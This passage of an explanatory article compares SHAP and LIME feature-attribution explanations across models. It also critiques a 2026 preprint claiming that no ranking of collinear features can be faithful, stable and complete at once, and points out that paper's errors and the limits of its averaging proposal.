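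Comparing explanations across such models gives a partial warning of errors. When the models agreed on the importance of the features, their rankings were usually closer to the truth, with a correlation across data sets of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was a much weaker guide to the direction of effects, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no guide to whether the ranking was right. Averaging LIME over several random seeds, or SHAP over several models, helped somewhat but didn't remove the tails. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about data and other methods to test them.

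### A claimed impossibility for correlated features

In the May 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads make a more sweeping claim. They argue that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the importance scores of the model it describes. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This sense of completeness is unrelated to that of Bilodeau and colleagues.

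Suppose one model relies more on debts and another relies more on the card balance. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. This proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from assuming that the two models exist. It also doesn't show that repeated runs on the same model and instance give different explanations, which is the sense of instability used so far.

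The argument depends on the assumption that such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features are interchangeable in the data, and the training procedure has no built-in preference, each will rank higher in half of all training runs. That is plausible if the symmetry is exact and ties are set aside, though they acknowledge that their argument for ruling out ties is informal. But real features are seldom interchangeable. Debts and card balance may be highly correlated while one predicts default slightly better, and with enough data most training runs would then rank the same one higher.

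Other parts of the preprint call for caution. It credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their paper proves that SHAP has both. It also claims that a lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group whenever the correlation is positive. But if the outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ and the features are standardised, with a correlation of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, a lasso keeps both, each with a slope of 0.93. The three authors, who describe themselves as independent researchers, checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms but not that the axioms describe real models. Their report of unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets needs independent replication.

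They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP importances and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This is a reasonable way for a researcher to avoid reading too much into one training run, and it fits the modest gains that Wang and colleagues found from averaging. It doesn't help explain why the applicant was refused, because her notice has to describe the model that scored her, even if a retrained version would have produced different reasons.
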